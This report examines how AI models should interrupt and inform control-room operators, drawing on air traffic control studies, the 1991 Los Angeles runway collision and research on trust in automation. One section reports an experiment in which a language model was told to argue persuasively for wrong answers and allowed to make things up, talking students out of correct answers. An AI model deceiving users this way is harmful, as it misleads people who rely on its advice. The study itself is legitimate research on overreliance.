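In the 2016 report, students got the handoff task wrong 31% of the time on average, and interruptions didn't change that rate. This may be because the handoff came about a minute after the interruption ended, so students had time to look around and remember it, whereas they had to deal with the deferred conflict immediately.

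Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, tested that explanation and found no support for it. They gave students the handoff instruction either 10 or 50 seconds before an interruption, and the aircraft was ready for handoff either immediately after the interruption or 40 seconds later. The interruption again lasted 27 seconds and involved managing a different sector. In the 70 students whose results they analysed, it had no detectable effect on errors or speed, even when the aircraft needed the unusual key immediately after the interruption.

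The remaining explanations concern the tasks themselves. An aircraft that was ready for handoff flashed blue, which showed the student when to act and where to look, though the student still had to remember the unusual key. A developing conflict gave no such signal before the aircraft were already too close. Judging whether two aircraft will meet is also harder than pressing a key. Wilson and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations and left the question to later research.

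Students made more errors as the delay between the instruction and the handoff grew from 37 to 77 and then 117 seconds, whether or not they were interrupted. Wilson and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which lengthening the delay from one minute to five had no such effect. They suggest that the people in that study had several deferred tasks at once, so each new instruction reminded them of the others.

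Remembering the handoff also made the students worse at preventing conflicts. They prevented 88% of conflicts when they had no deferred handoff to remember, and 82% of those that overlapped with one. They missed more conflicts when the overlap was longer. *Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Loft, 2014), a review of earlier simulations, describes the same kind of cost.

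When an assistant advises an operator to do something later, the operator has to remember to do it. "Check this line again in ten minutes" takes three seconds to read, but the operator then has to keep it in mind for ten minutes and may do everything else less well. It would be better for the assistant to keep the reminder and show it when it is due, although that means a second interruption.

After the 2019 experiment, 70% of the students named the deferred handoff as the task the interruptions had made hardest, even though their results showed no effect. RTE's designers want to use operators' feedback to learn when an assistant should speak. The students' mistake suggests that the designers should also measure what operators forget.

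All of these findings come from students with at most a few hours' training. Wilson told Dolan that expert controllers would be far less likely to forget, and that he would like to repeat the work with them. Experts also know where in their sector conflicts usually develop, so they have less to work out when they return to the screen. However, the Australian Psychological Society cites evidence that an interruption can affect the performance of people using complex displays, such as en route controllers, for several minutes. The students' error rates are probably much too high for professionals. The difference between tasks with a clear signal and tasks without one is more likely to apply to them, but nobody in these studies tested it on working controllers.

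### Eighty seconds an hour

If an assistant sends a controller ten messages an hour, and each takes six seconds to hear and adds two seconds of resumption lag, the messages would take up 80 seconds an hour, or about 2% of the controller's time. The two-second lag is taken from the tank game. Cutting each message to three seconds would reduce the total to 50 seconds an hour.

On those figures, the assistant seems to take up little of the controller's time. If one message in ten saved the controller two minutes of work, the assistant would save more time than its interruptions took.

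Now suppose that one message in five arrives while the controller has a deferred task to remember, and that one in 200 of those makes the controller forget it. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for working controllers. At these rates, a controller would forget one task per thousand messages, or one every 100 hours. In a centre with 20 controllers on duty, someone would forget a task every five hours. Each controller would also lose more than two hours in every 100 to the messages, but in eight-second pieces that usually fit between other jobs.

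Forgetting something after an interruption usually wouldn't matter much. If a controller forgets the second half of a climb clearance, the aircraft stays lower than it needs to and burns more fuel until the pilot asks to climb. Forgetting a conflict between two aircraft is far more serious. The harm a message does therefore depends heavily on what the operator is holding in memory, and an average over many messages obscures the few that could end in an accident.

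Lost time is also easier to notice than a forgotten task. A controller can see aircraft waiting when running eight seconds behind, but may feel that everything is under control after forgetting a task.

### Los Angeles, 1 February 1991

That evening, a USAir Boeing 737 landed on top of a small commuter aircraft waiting on a runway at Los Angeles International Airport. The official death toll of 34 excludes a passenger who died of burns 31 days later. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991).

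| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:04:11 | The controller begins trying to reach Wings West 5006, which needs to cross the runway but has left her radio frequency by mistake |
| 18:04:44 | She tells Skywest 5569 to taxi onto the runway and wait there |
| 18:05:16 | Wings West 5006 is back on the frequency, and she clears it to cross |
| 18:05:53 | She clears USAir 1493 to land on the same runway |
| 18:06:08 | Another aircraft, Wings West 5072, reports that it is ready for take-off |
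| 18:07 | USAir 1493 lands and hits Skywest 5569 |

The controller had to defer the Skywest aircraft's take-off clearance until another aircraft had crossed in front of it. In *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, Dismukes and Nowinski use the accident as an example of forgetting a deferred task.

The missing Wings West crew took up much of her attention. She called them four times in 41 seconds, and after they came back, she and the crew had some unnecessary conversation about what had happened. She once addressed them by the call sign of a flight she had handled more than four minutes earlier. At 18:05:16 she still remembered the Skywest aircraft, since she told the crossing crew that other traffic would hold in position. By the time she cleared the USAir flight to land, 37 seconds later, she had forgotten it. In its findings, the NTSB (1991) attributed the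 lapse to her preoccupation with another airplane.

Little in the controller's surroundings could have reminded her that Skywest 5569 was on the runway. It was dark, glare from the terminal lights made that part of the airport harder to see, and the aircraft's lights tended to blend into the runway lights. Wings West 5072, an aircraft of the same type, was moving along a nearby taxiway, and the NTSB concluded that she mistook it for Skywest 5569 and so believed that the runway was clear.

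Controllers tracked each flight with a paper strip, and the strip for Wings West 5072 might have shown the controller the mistake, but a colleague had misfiled it. When its crew called at 18:06:08, she asked where they were and joined a search for the strip. The NTSB names this search as one of the distractions that led to the accident, but by its own timings she had cleared the USAir flight to land 15 seconds before the call. The search can't have caused that decision, but it took up part of the last minute in which she could have looked at the runway again and told the USAir crew not to land.

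The NTSB rated the traffic as moderate, but it counted more than 60 radio communications in 3 minutes and 43 seconds, about one every four seconds. Most of what drew the controller's attention was a normal part of her job, and she couldn't have ignored an aircraft waiting to cross her runway.

The NTSB attributed the probable cause to the tower's managers and the FAA, not to the controller. The Los Angeles tower had dropped a step required by national standards, in which ground controllers marked each flight's strip and passed it on. That step would have given a second person a chance to notice the missing strip. Six weeks earlier, a supervisor had noted that the same controller had lost track of the separation between aircraft and used a wrong call sign, but he only discussed it with her.

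The radar display that showed aircraft on the ground was out of service at her position that night. The NTSB thought it probably wouldn't have prevented the collision, because a controller who has forgotten an aircraft has no particular reason to look for it on a screen. Software to give tower controllers audible and visual alerts was in development, but was at risk of delay because of technical problems.

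## Is a spoken message more disruptive than a written one?

Whether a spoken message is more disruptive than a written one depends mainly on whether the operator is already watching or listening to something. Speech tends to suit an operator who is watching a screen, and text one who is listening. But speech pulls people away from their work faster than text does, and they can't reread a spoken message afterwards.

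Operators often keep working while a message arrives, and the cost then depends on how well a person can do two things at once.

### Why some pairs of tasks clash

In an early theory of attention, each person has a single pool of mental effort that any two tasks must share. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens (2008) explains why he came to think there were several pools, a view called multiple resource theory. He had compared more than 50 studies of people doing two things at once and found that tasks interfered more when they needed the same kind of processing.

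Wickens separates mental resources in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action. Words use different resources from spatial information, such as positions on a map. Hearing uses different resources from seeing. Within vision, seeing fine detail, as in reading, uses different resources from the broad view people rely on to stay upright while walking or to keep a car in its lane.

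The theory also includes a simple score for a pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 points if automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four kinds of resource on which the tasks overlap, so the worst possible score is 8. The table shows the scores for pairs of a controller's tasks, counting every task as easy.

| Message from the assistant | While listening to a pilot | While scanning the radar screen |
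|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 5 | 3 |
| Written sentence | 4 | 5 |
| Symbol beside an aircraft | 3 | 6 |

The written sentence is only slightly better than the spoken one for a controller who is listening, because reading and listening both involve words. The score of 6 for the symbol is surely too harsh, because the scoring ignores that a symbol can be read at a glance while a sentence takes seconds. Wickens also notes that people can combine tasks more easily when both involve features of the same object, such as an aircraft's position and a mark on its tag.

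Similar content can also cause confusion, for example when someone has to remember one set of digits while taking in another. Controllers work with altitudes, headings, speeds and radio frequencies. A controller holding one altitude in mind could confuse it with another in the assistant's message, whether spoken or written.

In a driving simulator, a version of this scoring accounted for 98% of the differences between conditions in how drivers responded to hazards. It poorly predicted how well they stayed in lane, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. Wickens recommends the method for comparing designs, since it can't show whether an operator will cope with any of them. The method matters most when the tasks together exceed what the person can handle, so either form of message might do on a quiet night shift.

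### A voice gets attention at once

For someone watching a screen, a spoken message might be less disruptive than a written one because it uses a different sense, or more disruptive because sound seizes attention. *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources* (Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt, 2005) tested these two ideas against each other. Thirty-six students used a joystick to hold a drifting cursor in place, as a stand-in for steering a vehicle. About every ten seconds, they either heard or saw a phone number of four, seven or ten digits and had to say it aloud.

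The students responded 0.62 seconds after a spoken number began, compared with 0.90 seconds for a written number right next to the cursor. But the spoken numbers made their steering worse. They moved the joystick more just after a spoken number arrived, and their steering error was 10% larger while they were saying the number.

Wickens and colleagues attribute the disruption to the sudden start of the sound, because longer numbers were no more disruptive than shorter ones. Longer numbers should have been more disruptive if people stayed with a spoken message to avoid losing the rest of it. But even ten digits take only a few seconds to hear, so the result may not apply to an assistant that explains something for half a minute.

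Text lost its advantage when the students had to look away to read it. Once the number was 15 degrees from the cursor, speech was better for both tasks. At 70 centimetres from a screen, 15 degrees is about 19 centimetres. Beyond roughly 30 degrees the students had to turn their heads, and each further degree harmed their steering twice as much as one below 30. A written message on the next monitor may therefore be worse than a spoken one, even if the same message beside the operator's work would be better.

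Colcombe also found that audible alerts drew attention quickly at the expense of the other task. Researchers disagree about whether hearing itself is responsible, since the startle of a sudden noise or the effort of composing a spoken answer could produce a similar result. Steering needs almost constant attention, whereas a grid operator can usually look away from a map for a second without harm.

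### Two experiments with trainee controllers

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, tested visual and auditory interruptions. They recruited 52 men who had just finished four years of study in air traffic management, and 44 of them took part in the first experiment. Each man had to land five simulated aircraft by changing their heading, altitude and speed with a mouse, while keeping aircraft at the same altitude at least 3 miles apart.

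Half of the participants got a phone call as the third aircraft began its final approach. The caller asked them to tell the experimenter about a change to the following week's schedule. The interruption took about 15 seconds. The other half got the same call, apparently after they had finished the landings.

Afterwards, everyone rated three things on 100-point scales: how well they had understood the situation, how much attention it had demanded and how much attention they had been able to supply. The researchers combined the ratings as follows:

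situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The interrupted group averaged 73.2 and the others 86.4, a difference of about one standard deviation, which psychologists would call large.

But the formula makes the result hard to interpret. If the phone call only made the task feel 13 points more demanding, the score would drop by 13 even if the participant understood the traffic as well as before. The ratings are also the participants' own opinions. In an earlier radar simulation, most students blamed interruptions for spoiling a task that the interruptions hadn't affected.

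The second experiment used 80 new graduates, again all men, in four groups of 20. Half did the landing task, and the other half talked by simulated radio with a student playing a pilot, who asked to avoid bad weather in one scenario and then to land early because of low fuel in another. Partway through, each participant got either the phone call or a picture puzzle, in which they had 15 seconds to find at least nine heads hidden in the branches of a tree. The table shows the average situation awareness scores.

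| Primary task | Interrupted by a phone call | Interrupted by a picture puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft on a screen | 72.25 | 50.25 |
| Talking to a pilot | 66.5 | 74.5 |

Scores were lower when the interruption used the same sense as the task, as multiple resource theory predicts. The gap was 22 points (about 2.2 standard deviations) for the men watching a screen and 8 points (about 0.7 standard deviations) for those on the radio. Differences between the four groups accounted for 44% of the variation in scores.

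Zhou and colleagues also report that visual interruptions were worse overall, with an average of 62.4 against 69.4 for the phone call. That difference comes entirely from the men who were watching a screen. Among those on the radio, the phone call was worse, so a designer who relied on the overall average could make the wrong choice.

The picture puzzle is a poor substitute for a written message. Searching a drawing for heads is similar to searching a radar screen for converging aircraft, so a line of text might have been less disruptive. The phone call made people speak as well as listen. Everyone in the second experiment was interrupted, so the results don't show whether the puzzle hurt the radio group's performance at all. Each man also had only one interruption, and the researchers describe the work as exploratory. They suggest letting controllers choose whether to mark an important situation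 with a visual or an audible cue before they turn to an interruption, but they haven't tested this.

### Applying this to three rooms

A radar controller's eyes and ears are both busy. *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* (Ohneiser, 2026) describes how controllers take in most of their information by eye and use their hearing mainly for conversation. One of the worst times to speak to a controller is during a readback, when the pilot repeats an instruction and the controller checks it. Studies from the 1990s that Ohneiser cites found a mistake in about one readback in a hundred. If an assistant talked over the pilot, the controller could miss the only sign that the aircraft was about to descend to the wrong altitude.

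When the radio frequency is busy, a short text or symbol next to the aircraft on the controller's display is probably the better default. Speech may still be worth the risk in an emergency that the controller hasn't noticed.

Grid operators spend more of their time reading maps, lists and alarm logs, so they are often free to listen except during phone calls. This supports Chatterjee's case for spoken updates, especially in a room with so many screens that a written message might appear far from where the operator is looking. But a spoken list of five overloaded lines would be hard to remember, whereas the operator could reread a written one as needed.

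In a nuclear plant, a talking assistant would add another voice to the crew's spoken reports and repeat-backs, perhaps while an alarm horn is sounding. A written note beside the relevant step of the procedure would not add to the crew's conversation, but it would give the person reading the procedure more to read. None of the people in these experiments operated a power grid or a nuclear plant, so the advice for those control rooms is based on theory.

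### Speech, chat text and a silent mark

An assistant can also put a mark on the display, such as a symbol on an aircraft's tag, and explain it only when the operator asks.

| | Speech | Chat text | Silent mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Noticed almost at once, even by someone looking elsewhere | Noticed when the operator looks at the chat | Noticed when the operator looks at that part of the display |
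| Persistence | Gone when it ends, unless the software can repeat it | Stays on the screen | Stays until someone clears it |
| Masking of other speech | Can drown out a pilot, caller or colleague | None | None |
| Who else receives it | Everyone near a loudspeaker, or only the person wearing a headset | Anyone who can see the screen | Anyone with the same display |

Whether others should hear a spoken alert depends on the message. Two controllers sharing a sector may both need to know about a conflict, and a loudspeaker lets them hear about it at the same time, but it also interrupts the people at the next desk. If the controller wears a headset, a colleague may not realise that the controller is listening to a message and may start talking too.

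Whether the operator speaks or types to the assistant is a separate choice from how the assistant replies. In Huang, Huang and colleagues' *Situation Awareness of Conversational Assistants in the Age of LLMs* (2025), people walked around a university building checking rooms while they asked a remote human helper for information. Most preferred voice messages because typing while walking was difficult, though some had doubts about speaking where others could hear. A plant operator with both hands on the controls might also prefer to ask aloud, but the rest of the crew would hear the question and could mistake it for part of their own conversation.

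A mark is easy to miss and conveys little information. Ho, Nikolic and colleagues argue in *Not Now! Supporting Interruption Management* that uninformative signals leave operators unable to judge whether to turn to a new task. Operators may dismiss something important or drop their work for something trivial. The researchers studied signals that indicate how urgent the waiting task is and which sense it will require. In a control room, one symbol could mean that the assistant has something to show and another that it has something to say, with a stronger version of each for urgent matters.

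The design of the visual mark matters. Ohneiser describes one trial in which controllers preferred a change in a symbol's properties to a change in its colour. His own group built a prototype whose visual cues escalate in stages. Alerts can also be sounds without words. In another project he reviews, controllers of a remote airport tower liked a sound that indicated the direction from which an aircraft was entering their airspace. Controllers hear such a sound alongside the radio, but it doesn't give them more words to listen to.

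### Passengers and callers

Speech can compete with a visual task, as in the familiar case of talking on the phone while driving. A hands-free call leaves the driver's eyes and hands available, but Wickens and colleagues point out that it can still interfere with driving. Wickens treats phone use at the wheel as evidence that people often divide their attention badly.

A passenger who sees brake lights ahead can stop talking or point out the danger. A caller can't see the road, and may keep talking or wait for an answer just when the driver needs to concentrate.

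A colleague at the next desk is like a passenger talking to a driver, because they can hear the radio and see the controller lean towards the screen. A voice assistant is more like someone phoning the driver, unless engineers connect it to the radio, the phones and the display. Those connections might give it more information about the traffic than any passenger has about the road. It would still have to estimate how busy the controller was and stop talking when a pilot called. Full-duplex speech models, which can listen while they talk, make stopping easier.

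The comparison between drivers and control room operators has limits. A driver steers continuously, while an operator often works in steps and can pause between them. A conversation with a friend also lasts far longer than a six-second alert, and a machine may be easier to ignore than a person who expects a reply.

### Using speech to remove work

Speech technology can also help without producing speech. After telling a pilot to descend, a controller may have to enter the same instruction into the aircraft's radar label with a mouse. In *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023) used software to recognize the controller's side of the radio conversation and fill in the label.

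The software starts listening when the controller presses the button to talk. It converts the speech into text, picks out the call sign and the instruction, and displays the new value in purple. The controller can accept or reject the value with a click. If the controller does nothing for ten seconds, the software accepts it.

The software also uses surveillance data to identify nearby aircraft. The full paper, in the collection *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (2024), reports that it recognised 92.1% of complete commands with this data and 66.9% without it.

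Twelve Austrian controllers, with an average of eight years' experience, tried the system in a simulation of arrivals at Vienna. Each worked with and without it, at 30 and at 42 arrivals an hour. Judged only on the information needed for the labels, the software got 92.5% of commands right and 2.4% wrong, and returned nothing usable for the rest. Even so, the labels had half as many wrong or missing entries as when controllers filled them in by hand.

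Every five minutes, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 5. In heavier traffic, the average fell from 3.26 to 2.87 with the software. In lighter traffic, it fell only from 2.48 to 2.39, which could easily be chance. The controllers also completed more of a side task, naming the colour a word appeared in, which suggests they had more attention to spare.

The 4.3% given for workload in the abstract is a significance level, not the size of the reduction. It is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the software had no effect. The average score on the workload questionnaire fell by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Physical demand and effort improved most clearly, as one would expect from less clicking.

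The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit, because the trial required controllers to enter every instruction and their usual system in Vienna doesn't. A centre that introduced this rule would create much of the work that the software then removed. Automatic acceptance is also a risk, because a busy controller might not check a purple value within ten seconds. The software got the call sign wrong in about 0.6% of cases, and this kind of error can put an instruction on another aircraft's label.

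Recognising speech this well takes specialised training. In another study in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*, two recognisers trained on ordinary English had word error rates of 85% and 87% on radio recordings from Tangier and identified no call signs. After further training on air traffic recordings, the better one had an error rate of 9% and identified 93% of call signs. Those recognisers are now old, and current ones would probably do much better without the extra training, but the improvement supports Chatterjee's worry about accents, noise and technical vocabulary.

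Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety* that such systems were reliable enough for operations rooms. Ohneiser reached a similar view after 16 rounds of trials with more than 200 participants. Across his prototypes, which also included touch and eye tracking, data entry was up to 15% faster and errors fell by up to half. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. The systems he describes as already in air traffic control centres do at least one simpler job, recording data.

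## What makes operators trust an assistant too much or too little?

Operators tend to trust an assistant too little when it raises many false alarms, and too much when its explanations are fluent and operators seldom learn whether it was right. A controller who trusts the speech software from the Vienna trial completely won't catch the occasional wrong call sign, while one who doesn't trust it at all gets no benefit over filling in the labels by hand.

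### Trust and what the machine can do

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust alone doesn't determine what people do. An operator may trust a tool and still not use it, because there is no time to set it up or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

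Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's abilities and distrust when it falls short of them. Their examples include pilots who failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

An operator's trust can match an assistant's average reliability but be wrong for each of its functions. Suppose an assistant picks the correct alarm procedure 95% of the time, but only half the pressure dips it predicts occur. An operator who trusts both as if they were right about three-quarters of the time will double-check procedures needlessly and act on too many bad predictions. Lee and See would say this operator's trust lacks specificity, because it attaches to the whole system and not to each function. This mistake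 is easy to make with a conversational assistant because it presents procedures and predictions in the same confident prose.

### Trusting a warning and trusting silence

In the early 2000s, the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on a system's warning, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when the system gives no warning. In theory, a different kind of error weakens each. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to warnings late or not at all. Missed problems reduce reliance, so people keep checking the instruments themselves and neglect their other work.

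Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while they watched a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its permitted range and the student had to press a key. Three of the four groups had an aid, a synthetic voice that alerted them when it detected that the gauge was out of range. The researchers told these students whether their aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of mistake it would make.

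| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 seconds |

The results for misses matched the theory's prediction. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts in 0.37 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect aid, so their compliance was intact. But they relied on the aid less. They watched the gauge so closely that they overlooked only 5% of the aid's misses, and they followed the target less accurately as a result.

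False alarms harmed performance more than they should have in theory. Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to report a failure as those with no aid, presumably because they checked the gauge after each alarm, and they still agreed with 35% of the false ones. They also followed the target badly while the aid was silent. Because this aid never missed a failure and the students knew what kind of mistake to expect, they could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke, but they kept looking at it.

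An earlier experiment had produced similar evidence. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* tracked the eyes of pilots flying a simulated drone and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention towards the system gauges and away from other tasks. The study was too small to be conclusive.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spillover. False alarms are obvious and annoying, while misses may go unnoticed, so people may conclude from false alarms that the whole system is faulty. The voice also interrupted the false-alarm group far more often than the miss-prone group, which could have hurt their work regardless of whether they trusted the aid. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and with about eight students in each group, it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effects. Still,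 a designer who accepts extra false alarms to avoid any misses shouldn't count on operators to relax when the assistant is quiet.

### Why an accurate assistant can be wrong most of the time

Real problems are rare in a control room, so false alarms are hard to avoid even with an accurate assistant. Suppose one check in 200 concerns a real problem, and an assistant catches 95% of the real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the other checks. In 40,000 checks, it would catch 190 of the 200 real problems and raise 1,990 false alarms.

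| In 40,000 checks | 5% false alarm rate | 0.5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems reported | 190 | 190 |
| Real problems missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 199 |
| Share of messages that are right | 9% | 49% |

The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

share of messages that are right = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of checks that concern a real problem, c is the share of real problems the assistant catches, and f is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising c hardly increases the share of messages that are right. An assistant that caught every real problem but kept f at 5% would still be right in only 9% of its messages. Cutting f to 0.5% would make about half of them right.

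At the higher rate, an assistant that checked the grid every five minutes would give about seven false alarms in a 12-hour shift. At the lower rate, it would give about two every three shifts. In both cases, it would also give about two genuine warnings every three shifts.

A designer can lower the false alarm rate by making the assistant require stronger evidence before it alerts operators, but it will then miss more problems. If that change cut the catch rate from 95% to 80%, the assistant would miss 40 out of 200 problems instead of 10. Reducing false alarms without missing more problems takes better data or a better detector.

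Silence from the same assistant is excellent evidence that nothing is wrong. At the 5% rate, it stays silent in 37,820 checks and misses a problem in 10 of them, or about one in 3,800. A perfectly calibrated operator would therefore trust the assistant almost every time it stayed silent, while doubting nearly all of its messages. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were unable to make a similar distinction.

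### False alerts in real control centres

Working controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar data around 495 alerts that had warned US controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Of these, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If false alerts taught controllers to ignore the system, those at centres with a higher share of false alerts should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

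The air traffic controllers trusted the alerts neither too much nor too little. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but there was no sign that controllers were ignoring the true ones. Often they had already changed an aircraft's path before the alert came on. The researchers concluded that the alert software didn't need major changes, though it could help more with conflicts that are hard to picture, where controllers depended on it more.

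About 55% of those alerts were true, close to the 56% (40 of 72) in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group. Yet this mix of true and false warnings slowed the students badly and apparently did the controllers no harm. Controllers are experts, but they also watch the aircraft the alert is about and may have judged the situation before it appears, whereas the students had to work out a sum. An expert may be in the students' position when an assistant warns about a bearing temperature or a voltage three screens away.

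The radar study also covers false-alert rates only up to 58%, and some systems do much worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in centres handling cruising traffic were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They inferred this partly from how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 45%. In an upper-airspace system in West Africa, expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). An assistant that is right in 9% of its messages has an error rate in the same range as these systems, and the radar study gives little reason to think that controllers would keep heeding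 it.

### Frequent interruptions may not show up as distrust

Interruptions alone might make people trust automation less. In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024) had people use a basic flight simulator to follow a target, monitor systems and answer spoken messages. An automatic aid that was 70% reliable helped with the monitoring. The researchers varied how hard the target was to follow and how often the messages came.

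The number of messages made no difference to people's trust in the aid. People trusted it less when the target was harder to follow, even though the aid was no less reliable. When the target was easy to follow, they answered faster if messages were rare.

The interruptions came from the communication task, not from the aid, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant can interrupt without limit and keep operators' trust. It does suggest that trust ratings are a poor measure of how interruptions affect operators' work, since ratings can stay level while responses slow down, or drop because the operator is busy that day. Assistant trials that report trust scores, discussed in a later section, also need to measure operators' performance.

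### What conversation adds

Unlike an alarm horn, a language model can produce arguments for its output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting a model's wrong output or handing it decisions beyond its abilities. This is broader than relying on an alarm's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Most experiments measure overreliance as agreement with wrong answers.

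In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the model was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had given. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers. The table shows how often the model talked them out of it.

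| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students saw the correct answer each time | Students never saw the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to doubt the bad adviser. Those who didn't see them learned nothing useful, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Other students got only a one-line statement of the model's answer, which changed 17% of minds in the fifth round, compared with 42% for conversation.

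In another experiment with feedback, students followed the language model 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Across the experiments, trust generally started high and fell only when people saw the model make mistakes. Students whose adviser had been wrong every time could tell if they had seen the answers, but they couldn't tell whether the adviser was mistaken or deliberately misleading them.

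The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. No control room supplier would do this on purpose, so the percentages are probably too high for an honest assistant. The role of feedback is more worrying, because control room operators can check some predictions but not others. An operator soon finds out whether a plant assistant was right to predict a pressure dip in 12 minutes. But if a grid assistant warns that losing one line would overload another, and the first line stays up, the operator may never learn whether the warning was right.

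### Explanations persuade either way

People often ask for an explanation so that they can judge an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers attributed to a fictional language model. Some answers were wrong, some came with an explanation, and some came with links to sources.

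| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. They also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. Among people given a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of those who got no explanation said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who got an explanation. The main advantage of a conversational assistant over a printed message is that people can ask it follow-up questions, and a good explanation may discourage them from doing so.

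People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). A model that writes more consistently could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. Compared with a sparse display, a richer one raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. Over the whole experiment, about two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice, so participants both distrusted and overtrusted the adviser.

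Trained professionals can also trust an AI too much. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a mistake of their own in only 29. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which may matter in control rooms because an operator in the ten minutes after a reactor trip has less time than a pathologist.

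### Showing confidence

An assistant could show how sure it is, since fluent wording doesn't indicate this. Wording also affects people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Lee and See cite research in which people with dominant personalities tended to prefer a computer that told them what they should "definitely" do, while submissive people tended to prefer one that said "perhaps".

A confidence score is more useful when it matches how often the model is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes one way to produce such a score by having the model answer the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. This matched the model's real accuracy better than asking the model how confident it was. However, a model that learned a wrong fact in training can repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

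The experiment also changed the kind of help according to how much each person trusted the assistant. Thirty people worked with this version and 30 with an ordinary one. When trust was low, the rate at which people wrongly rejected advice fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. When trust was high, the rate at which they wrongly accepted it fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. These improvements are large, but the trial was small and used science questions, and both error rates stayed above 40%. The method also depends on knowing how much each person trusts the assistant, and an operator on shift may not want to keep reporting that.

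For unprompted warnings, the assistant's track record may be more useful than the model's confidence. A label such as "Possible overload; about one in ten of these warnings is real" gives an operator a reason to check but not to panic. Someone would have to keep the count up to date, and an operator who reads "one in ten" may decide to finish a phone call before checking. None of these studies tested such a label.

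### Giving sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People who opened a source tended to do better, especially when the model was wrong. They got 37.0% of those questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. They also spent about two minutes on each question instead of one. A grid operator planning for a problem two hours away has time for that, but a controller with two converging aircraft doesn't.

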